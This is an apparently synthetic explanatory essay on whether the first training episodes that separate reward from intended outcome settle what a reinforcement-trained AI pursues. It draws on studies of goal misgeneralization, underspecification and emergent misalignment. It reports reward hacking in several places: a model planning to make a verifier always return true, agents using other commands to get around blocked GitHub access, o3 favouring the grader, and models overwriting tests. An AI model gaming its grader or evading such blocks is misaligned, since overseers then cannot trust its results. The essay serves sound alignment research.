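# Whether the first episodes that separate reward from intended outcome decide what a trained AI pursues

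## Reward, intended outcome and the argument in outline

In reinforcement learning, a computer system attempts a task, something grades the attempt, and a training algorithm changes the system so that high-scoring behaviour becomes more likely. Developers of large language models apply it after pretraining, the stage in which a model learns to predict text. The score stands in for something the developers want, such as working software or a true answer. On many tasks it does this well, so a model that aims at a high score does the same things as a model that aims at what the developers want.

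Researchers in AI alignment, the field that studies how to get AI systems to pursue what people intend, disagree about which aim such training produces. According to one argument, the training leaves the aim undetermined, and the first few tasks on which score and intention diverge then settle it lastingly. If that is right, a few early tasks have a disproportionate effect, and developers have a reason to choose them carefully.

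### How a score changes a model

An *episode* is one attempt at a task, which a *grader* then scores. The grader can be a set of automatic test cases, a human rater, or a reward model, which is a separate neural network that imitates human ratings. The model attempting the task is also a neural network. Its weights, a very large collection of numbers, determine how it turns an input into probabilities for the next action. The training algorithm then slightly adjusts the weights so that, in similar situations, actions from high-scoring episodes become more probable and actions from low-scoring episodes become less probable. The model attempts further tasks with its new weights.

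In the simplest family of algorithms, policy-gradient methods, the strength of the nudge is proportional to what followed the action. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers*, an essay from a nonprofit AI safety laboratory, gives the quantity, known as the return:

$G_t = r_t + \gamma r_{t+1} + \gamma^2 r_{t+2} + \dots$

Here $r_t$ is the reward at step $t$, and $\gamma$ is a discount that makes later rewards count for less. Language models usually receive one reward, at the end of the episode, so without discounting, every action in the episode has the same return.

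Many implementations also subtract the average score from each attempt's score. Suppose a model makes eight attempts at a task, and three score 1 and five score 0. The average is 0.375, so each success gets a push of +0.625 and each failure a push of −0.375. If all eight had scored 1, every push would have been zero. Under this scheme, a task changes the model only if some attempts score better than others.

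The model's reasons are not an input to this calculation, so a good program gets the same score whether the model wrote it to help the user or to get the score. But the algorithm adjusts the weights that produced the model's action, so it may well strengthen whatever reasoning led to that action.

### A coding agent and a faulty test

Suppose a user asks a coding agent, a language model that can read and edit files and run programs, for a function that reports whether a given year is a leap year. The task comes with tests, which the agent can read and run. They call the function on particular years and compare the results with the expected answers. The agent scores 1 if every test passes and 0 otherwise. The developers want the user's problem solved, which here means a function that is right for every year. Years divisible by 4 are leap years, except that century years must be divisible by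 400. If the tests cover several hundred years, so that the easiest way to pass them is to write the correct rule, then passing the visible tests and solving the user's problem coincide.

Suppose that whoever wrote the tests forgot the rule about centuries, so the expected answer for 1900 is "leap year". The agent can write the correct rule and fail one test, or add a special case for 1900 and pass them all. It can also write the correct rule and tell the user about the mistake, which the developers would surely like best, but this also scores 0. This is a *divergent episode* because two candidate targets, passing the visible tests and solving the user's problem, require different actions. It is also a *grader error*, since the wrong function scores higher than the right one.

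Conflicts like this are common in practice. In *The State of Reward Hacking in AI*, a review for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, Rogero (2026) treats passing unit tests as a standard proxy, or measurable stand-in, for working code. The review collects cases in which models game the proxy, some of them from training itself. In one, an OpenAI model planned in its written reasoning to make a verification function always return "true". In another, the Qwen Team blocked some of the commands its agents could use to fetch material from GitHub, and the agents tried other commands to get around the block.

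So the argument's starting point, a training history in which reward and intended outcome have never diverged, idealizes how developers now train coding agents. It is more accurate for a developer who has put real work into repairing the graders, or for a particular kind of conflict between reward and outcome that has not yet arisen.

### Delivered reward, apparent reward, intended outcome

"The model got a high reward" can mean more than one thing. *Delivered reward* is the score that the algorithm in fact uses to update the network. *Apparent reward* is the score that the model has grounds to expect, for instance because the visible tests pass. The *intended outcome* is what the developers wanted the attempt to achieve. The leap-year task shows how each can part from the others:

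| What happens | Delivered reward | Apparent reward | Intended outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sound tests; the agent writes the correct rule | 1 | 1 | achieved |
| Wrong test for 1900; the agent adds the special case | 1 | 1 | missed |
| Wrong test for 1900; the agent writes the correct rule | 0 | 0 | achieved |
| The agent takes a shortcut that passes the visible tests; hidden tests, which set the score, expose it | 0 | 1 | missed |
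| The agent writes the correct rule; the scoring machine crashes and records a zero | 0 | 1 | achieved |

The distinction between delivered and apparent reward matters because the algorithm uses delivered reward, while the model can base its actions only on apparent reward.

Human raters often judge by appearances. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (Ngo, Chan and Mindermann, 2022) recounts an experiment in which a simulated claw was supposed to grab a ball. The system learned to place the claw between the camera and the ball, which looked like a grasp, and the human supervisors rewarded it. This is a clear case of *reward hacking*, which the paper defines as gaining high reward by exploiting a reward function that fails to match its designer's preferences. The delivered reward matched the apparent reward, but neither matched the intended outcome. Redwood Research's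 *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me* suggests that present language models similarly seek apparent success, and attributes this mostly to how graders score tasks that are hard to check. This explanation is the essayist's expectation, and is not backed by an experiment in which someone repaired the grading and saw the behaviour disappear.

If a model has met only episodes like the one in the table's top row, its behaviour gives no sign of which target it pursues. An observer who wants to know whether the agent aims at the tests or at the user's problem can put the matter as a bet:

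odds after watching = odds before watching × (probability of the behaviour if it aims at the tests ÷ probability of the behaviour if it aims at the user's problem)

As long as both aims lead to the same actions, the fraction equals 1, and even a million successful episodes do not change the odds. Those odds need not have been even to begin with. The Alignment Forum post *clarifying the role of the behavioral selection model* stresses that this matters because motives that produce identical behaviour in training can produce radically different behaviour in deployment, when the model does real work for users.

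Developers can get evidence by deliberately creating a situation in which reward and intended outcome diverge. Redwood Research describes "honest tests", in which developers truthfully offer a model full control of its own training process inside an isolated container and see whether it sets its reward to the maximum. The model may not believe the offer. Unlike a divergent episode in training, such a test measures the model without changing it, provided no update follows.

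### Reward-seeking and goal misgeneralization

*Reward-seeking* means choosing actions because they are expected to earn reward. Redwood Research describes the classic reward-seeker as wanting high reward on the current episode. If it found a bug that let it overwrite the reward number the training algorithm uses, it would do so, even if the tests still failed and the logs showed a low score. An agent that merely has a habit of adding a special case whenever a test fails would have no use for the bug, though both agents get past the faulty test for 1900 and both are reward hacking.

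Informed people differ widely on how likely reward-seeking is. In *AI Goals Forecast*, a companion to a scenario about the near future of AI, Kokotajlo (2025) reports three forecasters' guesses of 50, 5 and 20 per cent that reward or reinforcement would feature prominently among the goals of an imagined advanced system. Some newer evidence favours the higher figure. Rogero summarizes a 2026 experiment on OpenAI's model o3 by OpenAI and Apollo Research, which evaluates AI systems. The experimenters fine-tuned o3 (trained it further) on assumptions about what people wanted and what the grader favoured, then looked at cases where the two conflicted. o3 leaned strongly towards the grader, and more so the longer its training had run. This result shows how one course of training moved one model, but not whether different early episodes would have moved it elsewhere, which is the question here.

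A model can also learn an unintended goal from correct feedback and then pursue it competently in new situations, which is called *goal misgeneralization*. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch et al., 2021) gave the first demonstrations. In the best-known one, an agent learned to play CoinRun, a video game in which the player dodges enemies and obstacles to reach a coin worth 10 points. During training, the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level. When the experimenters then put it in random places, the agent generally ignored it and ran to the end, still dodging enemies and obstacles capably.

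Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022), in *Goal Misgeneralization*, turned this into a more general definition with three conditions. In the new situation, the model must still have the capabilities that the intended goal needs, its behaviour must not fit that goal, and its behaviour must fit some other goal. "Fit" refers only to behaviour, so the definition does not require the network to contain an explicit goal or anything like a desire.

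One of their examples bears closely on reward. An agent had to visit coloured spheres in the right order, and during training an expert bot showed it the way. The experimenters then swapped in a bot that visited the spheres in the wrong order. The agent followed it and was penalised repeatedly, even though it could observe its past reward. It had evidently learned to follow its partner. When the experimenters flipped the agent's view upside down, it got stuck, which is a failure of capability and less worrying for most purposes.

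If the agent in the coding example was trained only on sound tests but changes its code to pass a faulty one in deployment, it has misgeneralized in this sense. Its goal was to pass the tests, even though every score it received was correct. Reward-seeking can arise the same way, because "earn reward" is also an unintended goal that fits the training record when all the grading has been correct.

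CoinRun also gives the first hints about whether early divergences could matter, and they are mixed. When Langosco and colleagues placed the coin at random in just 2% of the training levels, the agents went for the coin far more often, so a small share of divergent episodes can strongly affect what an agent pursues. But those levels were mixed in with the ordinary ones rather than placed before them, so the result doesn't show whether order matters. The agents that never saw a misplaced coin behaved consistently across random seeds (repeated training runs with different random starting points). That is what one would expect if the agents had already learned to run to the right before any level separated the coin from the wall.

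### The argument in four steps

The argument that the first divergences decide runs as follows.

1. Before any divergence, the target is open. Several candidate targets would have produced the behaviour rewarded so far, and different first divergent episodes would settle the matter differently, all else being equal.
2. The first divergent episodes push the model towards one candidate, because the score now favours the action that this candidate recommends.
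3. The push lasts, because it shapes what the model does next and therefore what it learns next.
4. So what comes first decides how the model generalizes.

Step 1 is the claim that the model's target is still undecided before reward and intended outcome first diverge, not only that an observer cannot tell which target it has. The CoinRun agents suggest that a target can already be fixed even when behaviour does not reveal it. In that case, the choice of first divergence would not decide the target.

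Step 3 depends on the fact that in reinforcement learning the model generates its own training data. If the faulty test for 1900 comes early and the special case receives a reward of 1, the agent becomes somewhat more likely to try a special case on the next faulty test, and if that test has the same flaw, the behaviour is reinforced again. An agent that early training instead steered away from special cases, perhaps because a hidden test caught one, may seldom try another, and the algorithm cannot reinforce an action that the model never takes. We need evidence from actual training runs to know how strong this effect is and whether it outlasts thousands of further updates. Both matter because to *settle* a target, as the word is used here, is to make one candidate govern behaviour in later divergences and keep doing so under ordinary further training.

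Four rival views reject the conclusion. The first is that the target was settled before any divergence by the training method's inductive bias, its tendency to find some solutions rather than others that fit the data equally well. The second is that the model ends up pursuing reward whatever the order of episodes. As Kokotajlo sets out the case, a capable model that aims at anything else will sometimes score lower than it could, and each time the training will shift it towards reward. The third, developed in the behavioral selection model, is that order is irrelevant because the target that prevails is whichever one earns the most reinforcement over the whole of training, whether that is reward or something else. The fourth is that early episodes do have an effect but later training can override it, so a developer who dislikes what the first divergences produced can train it away.

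## What it means for a target to be open

Step 1 of the argument is that several targets fit everything the model has done so far, and that training could still take the model to more than one of them. It is easy to show that several targets fit, but whether the choice between them is still open depends on what training would do next, which few experiments address directly.

### Several goals, one training record

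Krakovna and Kramar (2023), in *Power-seeking can be probable and predictive for trained agents*, give the first claim a precise form. They represent a goal as a reward function $\theta$, which assigns a number to every state the environment can be in. Let $S_{\text{train}}$ be the states that the agent visited in training, and $\pi(s)$ the action that the trained agent takes in state $s$. The *training-compatible goal set* is then

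$G_T = \{\theta : \text{for every } s \in S_{\text{train}},\ \pi(s) \text{ has the highest expected reward under } \theta\}$

A goal belongs to the set if an agent that wanted only that goal would have had no reason to act differently anywhere in training. In CoinRun, the set contains reward functions for reaching the coin and others for reaching the end of the level.

The set of compatible goals nearly always has many members. The rewards of states that the agent never visited do not affect the training record, so a compatible goal stays compatible if those rewards are rearranged. Ten unvisited states with ten different rewards, for example, allow 3,628,800 arrangements. Taken literally, the definition even includes a goal that gives every state a reward of zero, because every action then ties for best.

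A target is open only if at least two members of this set call for different actions in some later episode, since otherwise there is nothing to decide. But this is not enough, because the network may already *lean* one way, meaning that if it met a divergent episode now, with no further training, it would act on one candidate more often than the other. Krakovna and Kramar set leanings aside by assuming, as an explicit simplification, that training picks a goal uniformly at random from the set. Under this and other assumptions, they prove that a trained agent that could shut down in a new situation is likely to avoid it. But a real network does not pick a goal at random when training ends. The weights that produced its behaviour in training also produce its behaviour in the next episode, and they may heavily favour one compatible goal.

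### Unknown, mixed and absent targets

A target can be unknown to observers without being open, as with the CoinRun agents. The experimenters did not retrain the agents before moving the coin, so they only discovered what the agents were already pursuing.

A model can also have a mixture of targets. The essay *What goals will AIs have?* distinguishes weighted compromises, in which a model trades off several goals at once, from if-else compromises, in which it pursues different goals in different contexts. A coding agent with an if-else compromise might satisfy the tests when no person will read its code, and solve the user's problem when someone will. This arrangement could be stable, even if an observer who saw both behaviours might think the agent was undecided.

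Shah and colleagues trained an agent that ended up with something like a weighted compromise. It earned points for apples and lost them when monsters caught it, and it could pick up shields that destroyed the monsters. The training episodes lasted only 25 steps, during which monsters were almost always present, so collecting shields was nearly always sensible. In episodes of 200 steps, the agent often destroyed all the monsters and then kept collecting shields when it could have been collecting apples, though less consistently than an agent that always preferred shields would have.

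Finally, a network may have no target. Langosco and colleagues compare how well two kinds of explanation account for a route through a small grid, one in which the policy pursues a goal and one in which it follows a rule with no goal. In their example, the probability of being goal-directed was 0.9999 for a policy that headed for the wrong square, and 0.07 for one that had memorised a single route and behaved randomly when it started elsewhere. We can't tell from a policy's present lack of a target whether different first divergences would give it different targets, or whether later training would give it the same target whatever came first.

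### The branching comparison

A definition of openness therefore has to refer to further training. Suppose developers save a coding agent just before its first divergence and make copies. They give some copies a few divergent episodes in which the score favours passing the visible tests. They give the other copies the same number of episodes, on similar tasks, in which the score favours solving the user's problem. All the copies then go through identical further training. At the end, the developers test them, without updating them, on divergences that none of them has met before. This is a *branching comparison*. If $M$ is the saved model, $a$ and $b$ are the two sets of first divergences, $C$ is the common training, and $P$ is the share of test episodes in which a model acts for the visible tests, the result is

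$D = P(C(a(M))) - P(C(b(M)))$

The target is open between these two candidates if $D$ is clearly above zero and stays there as the common training gets longer.

A hypothetical example shows why the common training matters. Suppose that right after the first divergences, one branch games the tests in 90% of cases and the other in 20%. If 10,000 further episodes leave them at 80% and 30%, $D$ is 50 percentage points and the first divergences have had a lasting effect. If both branches end up at 75%, $D$ is zero. In that case the first divergences made the branches behave differently, but the common training erased the difference, so the target was not open in the sense that matters for the argument.

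Training has a random element, so each branch needs several copies, and the difference between branches has to exceed the spread within them. "Identical" training means the same tasks, graders and settings, but not the same data, because each copy generates its own attempts. The answer also depends on what the common training contains, since a difference that persists through thousands of episodes without divergences might vanish once training regularly includes divergences that all favour one side.

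The branching comparison tests whether different further training would lastingly change what the model pursues. The weights at the moment of saving already determine how often the model would add the special case for 1900 in the leap-year task, but they don't by themselves make its target closed. A model that would add the special case nine times out of ten still has an open target if a few contrary episodes would permanently reverse that tendency, while one that would add it half the time has a closed target if both branches end in the same place. The result of the comparison is the same whether or not one calls the unchanged network's disposition its "real goal".

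### Runs that score alike and generalize differently

The closest evidence comes from studies that repeat the same training with different random seeds, the numbers that fix a run's random choices. These studies are not branching comparisons, because their runs do not have different first divergences. But they show whether a training record leaves the outcome open to influences much smaller than a divergent episode.

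In *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together*, McCoy, Min and Linzen (2019) fine-tuned BERT, an early language model, 100 times on the same data to judge whether one sentence follows from another. The runs started from the same pretrained weights and differed only in the order of the examples and the initial weights of a small classifier on top. On new examples similar to the training data, they all scored between 83.6% and 84.8%.

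The experimenters then tested the models on sentences where it is a mistake to assume that one sentence implies another whenever it uses only words from the other. A model relying on this shortcut would wrongly judge that "the doctor visited the lawyer" implies "the lawyer visited the doctor". On sentences like these, accuracy ranged from 0% to 66% across runs, with a mean of 19%, where guessing would give 50%. Most runs therefore produced models that tended to use the shortcut, but how strongly they did so depended on details that would seem too minor to record.

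The same 100 runs had similar scores on passives, where the model has to recognize that "the senators were helped by the managers" does not imply "the senators helped the managers". Every run scored between 0% and 4%. The same training almost completely settled how the models generalized in this case but not in the other, so it makes little sense to ask whether a model's target is open without naming the candidate targets. McCoy and colleagues suggest that in the cases where runs vary, many solutions fit the training data and a learner with weak biases is about equally likely to reach any of them.

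In *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (2020), D'Amour, Heller and colleagues call a training procedure *underspecified* if it can return many models that perform equally well on held-out data from the same source. They varied arbitrary choices, such as the random seed, in systems for computer vision, medical imaging, language and health records, then stress-tested the resulting models outside the training conditions. They found evidence of underspecification in every application. Their design also helps to explain why a model has a defect. Models that differ only in these arbitrary choices should share the defect if something systematic in the data or the method pushes towards a bad solution, but should differ from one another if the training record leaves the matter open.

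Newer experiments use small language models that learn one of two competing rules. In *Sometimes I am a Tree* (Qin, Saphra and Alvarez-Melis, 2024), the model turns statements into questions. For "My unicorn does move the dogs that do wait", moving the first auxiliary verb to the front gives the same question as moving the main clause's auxiliary. For "My unicorn who doesn't sing does move", only the main-clause rule gives a grammatical question. All the question examples in training were ambiguous, meaning that they fit both rules. Across 50 seeds for each mix of training data, every model scored 100% on new ambiguous sentences. On sentences that separate the rules, the runs that stabilized scored either 100% or 0%, so each applied one rule throughout. With some mixes, different seeds settled on different rules. Other runs never stabilized, and their accuracy swung up and down during training.

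In *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025) repeated this with 80 seeds per setting and varied the size of the model. On one mix of data, three-layer models clustered around 70%, applying neither rule consistently. With six layers, most runs reached 100% and some ended at 0%, so the larger models applied a rule more consistently, but not all of them applied the same one.

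Increasing a model's size can also remove variation between runs. In the same work, the experimenters randomly reset the last layers of two versions of Qwen2.5, a family of pretrained language models, and trained each 80 times on the same mix of news text and multiple-choice questions. The version with 0.5 billion parameters relearned the answer format in some runs but not others, while the version with 1.5 billion relearned it every time. This is weaker evidence about targets because the smaller model's runs differed in whether they succeeded, not in how. Still, it is a reason not to assume that variation seen in small models carries over to the far larger ones that developers deploy.

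These results partly support Step 1. Equally good training runs can end with different rules, and slight causes can decide which rule a run ends with. Dodge and colleagues (2020), cited by Zhao and colleagues, concluded that initial weights and data order contribute about equally to the variation. But nearly all of this evidence comes from supervised learning, where the examples are the same whatever the model does, and the outcomes are rules of grammar and inference rather than aims. The runs also had different histories throughout training. By the end, each may have settled firmly on its own rule, so a divergence at that point would have come too late to change it.

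### CoinRun as a case of inductive bias

CoinRun shows the opposite pattern. Getting the coin and reaching the end of the level were both in the training-compatible set, yet the agents headed for the end of the level in run after run. By D'Amour and colleagues' reasoning, such uniformity has a systematic cause, which here was presumably the inductive bias of the network and the training algorithm. Langosco and colleagues expect an agent to learn a stand-in for the intended goal when the stand-in uses simpler features or gives more frequent guidance. Going right, for example, is simpler because the agent doesn't have to recognise a coin.

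Measuring how completely the agents ignored the coin takes some care, because an agent that runs right will often bump into it. A replication, *CoinRun* (2023), trained the agent on 100,000 levels with the coin at the end and then tested it on 50,000 levels with the coin elsewhere. The agent got the coin in 59.13% of the test levels, while a crude program that only moved or jumped right at random got it in about 55.5%. The gap of 3.63 percentage points may reflect only the trained agent's skill at avoiding monsters and lava.

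Langosco and colleagues also tested what the agent was running towards by making the end wall permeable. In all 114 episodes in which the agent reached the wall, it kept going through it. But training also produces a second component, the critic, which estimates how much reward is still to come, and its estimates were highest just before the wall. The two components had therefore learned different stand-ins for the coin, so the word "target" describes the agent's behaviour better than it describes the whole network. A maze agent from the same work leaned similarly clearly one way, choosing colour over shape in 89% of trials although training had never required it to choose between them.

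This suggests that inductive bias can give an agent a definite leaning before any divergence. But misplacing the coin in 2% of the training levels largely prevented it, and larger shares helped further. One of the maze experiments required more contrary evidence. The agent was supposed to find a piece of cheese, which during training lay somewhere within a region in the upper right corner, and it kept using the location as a guide unless the region was quite large. The likely reason is that going to the corner first barely reduced its reward when the cheese was close by. The effect of divergences therefore depends on how much reward is at stake in them as well as how often they occur.

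### The case that the target is already settled

A mathematical version of the rival view starts from the preference for simple solutions. Pepin Lehalleur, Hoogland and colleagues (2025), in *You Are What You Eat*, draw on singular learning theory, which describes how a Bayesian learner divides its belief among regions of a network's possible weights. Let $u$ be a simple solution and $v$ a complicated one, and let $U$ and $V$ be the regions around them. After $n$ training examples, leaving out smaller terms, their result gives

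$\log \frac{p(U)}{p(V)} \approx n\,[\ell(v) - \ell(u)] + [\lambda(v) - \lambda(u)]\,\log n$

Here $\ell$ is the average loss, or error, on the examples, and $\lambda$ measures complexity. If the two solutions have behaved the same on every example, their losses are equal, so the first term is zero and only the second remains, which grows with $n$. If the complexities differ by 1, for example, the odds after 10,000 ambiguous examples favour the simple solution by about 10,000 to 1. On this account, ambiguous training does not leave the target open, and more of it favours the simple solution more strongly.

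The same formula only partly supports each side. Suppose that ten of the 10,000 examples are divergent, and that the simple solution incurs one extra unit of loss on each. The first term is then −10 and the second is +9.2, so ten examples are enough to outweigh the simple solution's advantage. Because $\ell$ is an average, it does not matter whether the ten came first or last. A learner that followed the formula would favour the simple solution before any divergence and give it up on modest evidence, but the first divergences would have no more influence than later ones. Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues caution that ordinary training does not necessarily find the solutions that a Bayesian learner would favour. The formula also assumes a fixed source of examples, whereas a model in reinforcement learning produces its own.

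For language models, the strongest version of the rival view concerns pretraining. Before a coding agent attempts its first task, it has read about test suites, users and graders, and about programs that cheat. *What goals will AIs have?* includes the hypothesis that an AI's final goals may depend on tendencies created by pretraining. Qin and colleagues' experiment shows a similar effect on a small scale. Their models had to copy statements as well as form questions, and the experimenters varied how many of the statements had a clause in the middle, as in "My unicorn who doesn't sing does move". When none did, all 50 runs failed to learn the main-clause rule. When all did, the runs strongly favoured it. The copied statements therefore decided whether the models favoured the main-clause rule, since every question in training fitted both rules.

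Researchers at Anthropic tested the idea on reward hacking in 2025. They further trained language models on synthetic documents that discussed whether Anthropic's model Claude tends to hack its rewards, without demonstrating how. Documents claiming that Claude tends to do this made related behaviour more common, including occasional attempts to overwrite the tests in coding tasks. Such behaviour stayed the same or decreased when the documents claimed the opposite. So text alone can make a model lean towards reward hacking before it has been trained with a faulty grader. However, later training of the kind developers use on their products removed the most severe behaviour, which would be surprising if the target were already settled.

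Two newer works study *emergent misalignment*, in which fine-tuning a model on one narrow kind of bad behaviour makes it behave badly much more widely. *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods* (2026) describes a synthetic setting in which the experimenters varied how much of a misaligned variant of the data the model saw in pretraining. They then trained the model on the aligned variant and finally fine-tuned it on a narrow part of the misaligned one. On a hard task, more exposure in pretraining made the misalignment spread further, raising the ratio of broad to local change from about 0.20 to about 0.37. Exposure made little difference on an easy task. It is still unknown whether these results hold for natural language.

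*What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (2026) comes closer to addressing whether the outcome was open. It found that a model's internal activity on the evaluation questions, recorded before narrow fine-tuning, could predict how well aligned its answers would be afterwards. It also varied the learning schedule for one such fine-tuning to see whether training could settle on a different solution, but found no strong runs that were better aligned overall and fit the training data equally well. Both findings are consistent with the view that the model before fine-tuning largely determines the outcome. But every schedule used the same data, all of which pushed the model in the same direction. Fine-tuning that pushed in the opposite direction might have had a very different result.

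### Telling a weak lean from a settled target

A test that doesn't update the model can detect a lean but not how firm it is. For the runs that oscillated in Qin and colleagues' experiment, even the direction of the lean would depend on when the model was saved. Testing several saved versions would at least detect a lean that is still changing.

Only further training that pushes against the lean can show how firm it is. Testing this in CoinRun would take little compute. An experimenter could copy the finished agent and train both copies on the same few hundred levels with the coin moved, rewarding one for touching the coin and the other for reaching the end. Both copies would then train on the original levels, where the two goals coincide, and finally be tested on levels with moved coins, without further updates. If both ran right, that amount of contrary training had not been enough to shift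 the agent. If the copy rewarded for touching the coin kept collecting it, the original lean was weak, however uniform it had looked across seeds. If that copy collected coins for a while and then drifted back to running right, the lean would be firm in the relevant sense, because ordinary training restores it.

Two variations would make the result more informative. One is to vary the number of contrary levels, because almost any target will change after enough of them, and one that changes after ten is very different from one that changes only after a million. The other is to start the branches from earlier saved versions of the agent. If branches from the early versions split lastingly and those from later versions do not, the target closed during training that did not separate the candidates, and the experiment would show roughly when.

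One study offers some evidence of what a settled outcome looks like inside a network. Juneja and colleagues (2022), as summarized in *Understanding the Inner Workings of Language Models Through Representation Dissimilarity* (2023), re-examined McCoy and colleagues' 100 models. The models that relied on the shortcut and those that generalized better lay in separate basins, meaning regions of low loss with higher loss between them. More training on the same data would therefore be unlikely to move a model from one basin to the other. A divergent episode, however, adds a case on which one of the two solutions does badly. That raises the loss in that solution's basin but not in the other, so the barrier between them may no longer hold.

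## What one divergent episode changes: the case of a rare grader error

Step 2 of the argument is that the first divergent episodes push the model towards one candidate target. Whether an episode pushes the model at all depends on what the model tries in it, and the strength of the push depends on how the algorithm turns scores into updates.

### What the agent tries on a faulty test

Suppose the coding agent attempts the leap-year task 16 times with the wrong test for 1900. If it adds the special case in two attempts and writes the correct rule in the other 14, subtracting the average score gives each special case a push of +0.875 and each correct program a push of −0.125. The algorithm treats the special case exactly as it would treat a real solution. *Coding or Cheating?* (2026) makes the same point about coding agents that find the answer in their environment instead of working it out.

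If the agent writes the correct rule in all 16 attempts, the grader marks them all down equally, so no attempt gets a push and the model doesn't change. Some other algorithms compare each score with a prediction of that score. If the prediction was 1, every correct program gets a push of −1, which shifts probability from the correct rule to everything else the agent might do. An agent that wrote the correct rule 90% of the time, a broken program 9% and the special case 1% might move to 80%, 18% and 2%. So marking down correct work can make the exploit slightly more likely, but it makes broken programs more likely in the same proportion.

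The alignment researcher Alex Turner has argued that reward reinforces only behaviour that occurs. If all 16 attempts are correct, the algorithm has no exploit to reinforce, even though an exploit would have scored 1. *Rate or Fate?* (Rad, Filom and colleagues, 2026) derives the same limit from a mathematical model of reinforcement learning, in which behaviour that starts with a probability of zero stays at zero.

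A language model rarely gives any behaviour a probability of exactly zero, but in practice a behaviour matters only if it turns up among the attempts. If the agent adds the special case in 1% of attempts, then about 85% of the time none of the 16 attempts will include it, and the first exploit will come at about the seventh faulty test on average. If the agent adds it in 0.01% of attempts, the first exploit will come at about the 625th. The first faulty test a model meets is therefore often not the first to change it.

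### How a rare exploit becomes common

A toy model, invented for illustration, shows what happens once exploits do turn up. Let $p$ be the chance that the agent exploits a fault when it meets one, $e$ the share of episodes that contain a fault, $g$ the extra reward from exploiting it, and $\eta$ the learning rate, which sets the size of each adjustment. The simplest thing to track is the log-odds of exploiting, $\ln\frac{p}{1-p}$, which are 0 when $p$ is 50% and about −4.6 when $p$ is 1%. On average, each update moves them by

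$\eta \, e \, g \, p(1-p)$

The factor $p$ appears because the algorithm can reinforce only the exploits that the agent tries, and $1-p$ appears because an agent that always exploits leaves nothing to compare the exploits with. The log-odds do not change if no episode is faulty ($e = 0$) or if exploiting gains nothing ($g = 0$).

Adding up these small moves gives the number of updates that take the agent from a starting chance $p_0$ to 50%:

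$\frac{1}{\eta e g}\left[\frac{1}{p_0} - \frac{1}{1-p_0} + 2\ln\frac{1-p_0}{p_0}\right]$

This comes to about $108/(\eta e g)$ updates if the agent starts at 1%, but only about $13/(\eta e g)$ if it starts at 10%. With $\eta$ and $g$ both set to 1 and one episode in a hundred faulty, those are roughly 10,800 and 1,300 updates. An agent that starts at 1% needs nearly nine-tenths of its updates just to reach 10%. Anything that starts the agent at 10%, such as examples of special-casing in the text it learned to imitate beforehand, would therefore cause exploiting to become the norm about eight times sooner.

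This supports Step 2, but the equation does not support Step 3, the claim that the early push lasts. In this model, the final value of $p$ depends only on its starting value and the sum of $\eta e g$ over all updates. On episodes where exploiting loses reward, for instance because a hidden test catches it, $g$ is negative and the sum goes down. A hundred updates in favour of exploiting and a hundred equally strong ones against it leave $p$ where it began, whichever set comes first. Early episodes count only as much as later ones, as one would expect from the behavioral selection model. If first divergences have a special effect, it must come from something the equation leaves out, such as luck in what the agent samples or what the agent infers from the reward.

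### How group scoring amplifies rare successes

Group relative policy optimization (GRPO), a popular algorithm for training language models, makes one further change to the scores. After subtracting the average, it divides by the group's standard deviation, a measure of how spread out the scores are:

$A_i = \dfrac{r_i - \text{mean}(r)}{\text{std}(r)}$

Here $r_i$ is the score of attempt $i$, and $A_i$ is its *advantage*, which determines how strongly training reinforces or discourages that attempt. Implementations add a tiny constant to the denominator so that it is never zero. If 8 of 16 attempts succeed, each success has an advantage of 1.0. If only one succeeds, the average score is 0.0625, the standard deviation is about 0.24, and the success has an advantage of about 3.9. Without dividing by the standard deviation, the advantages would be 0.5 and 0.94.

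The only successful attempt at a hard task may be a brilliant solution or an exploit, and the formula treats the two alike. Gupta and Joshi (2026) say in *Checking the Checkers*, a review of 58 studies of faulty graders, that GRPO amplifies whatever the grader accepts, including wrong answers.

Eight successes at 1.0 still add up to more than one at 3.9, so common behaviour keeps an edge, but a smaller one. Rad and colleagues derived an equation for GRPO that has the same form as the toy model's but also divides by the standard deviation. Their equation gives the waits in the right-hand column below for a fault where exploiting it is the only way to score.

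| Chance of exploiting at the start | Updates to reach 50%, average subtracted only | Updates to reach 50%, group-normalized |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 1,013/(ηeg) | 63/(ηe) |
| 1% | 108/(ηeg) | 20/(ηe) |
| 10% | 13/(ηeg) | 5/(ηe) |

Starting at 10% instead of 1% now shortens the wait by a factor of about four rather than eight. The right-hand column assumes large groups. With only 16 attempts per group, an agent starting at 1% takes longer than the column shows, because most groups contain no exploit to amplify.

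The right-hand column also does not depend on the gain $g$. If the special case scored 1 and the correct program 0.9, the spread of scores would shrink along with the gain, and one special case in 16 would still have an advantage of 3.9. The maze agent that kept heading for the corner had little reward at stake, but under group normalization a small difference in reward can have as much effect as a large one, provided that nothing else makes the scores vary.

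### Reward-seeking without grader errors

The toy model follows a single exploit. *Physics of RL*, an essay from March 2026, applies similar arithmetic to reward-seeking. In each environment, or type of task, the expected reward is

$R = pS + (1-p)L$

where $p$ is the model's propensity to reason about reward, $S$ is its average reward when it does so, and $L$ is its average reward when it relies on skills specific to the task. The difference $S - L$ is the *skill gap*, and it does the work that $g$ did above.

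Unlike $g$, the skill gap changes during training, because each skill improves faster the more attempts rely on it. If the task-specific skill catches up while reward-seeking is still rare, reward-seeking stops growing. Reward-seeking can also prevail with no initial gap if its skill improves fast enough.

The essay's main result concerns transfer between environments. When reasoning about reward becomes more common in one environment, it also becomes somewhat more common in similar ones. If this habit and the skill of reasoning about reward transfer well, task-specific skills hardly transfer, and there is a skill gap to begin with, then reward-seeking takes over once the number of environments passes a threshold, the *critical diversity*. This threshold is higher when reward-seeking is rarer at the start, and the relation is close to a straight line on logarithmic axes. A low starting propensity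 therefore offers only limited protection, since enough variety in training can make up for it.

Reward-seeking could spread even without a faulty grader. A coding agent might do better on sound tests by asking itself what they are likely to check, and that would be enough for a skill gap. Removing every grader error would stop exploits from earning reward, but what the agent pursues might still be largely decided before it encounters its first faulty test. Transfer also extends the effect of a rare error, because an exploit that succeeds in one type of task could make the same reasoning more common in others.

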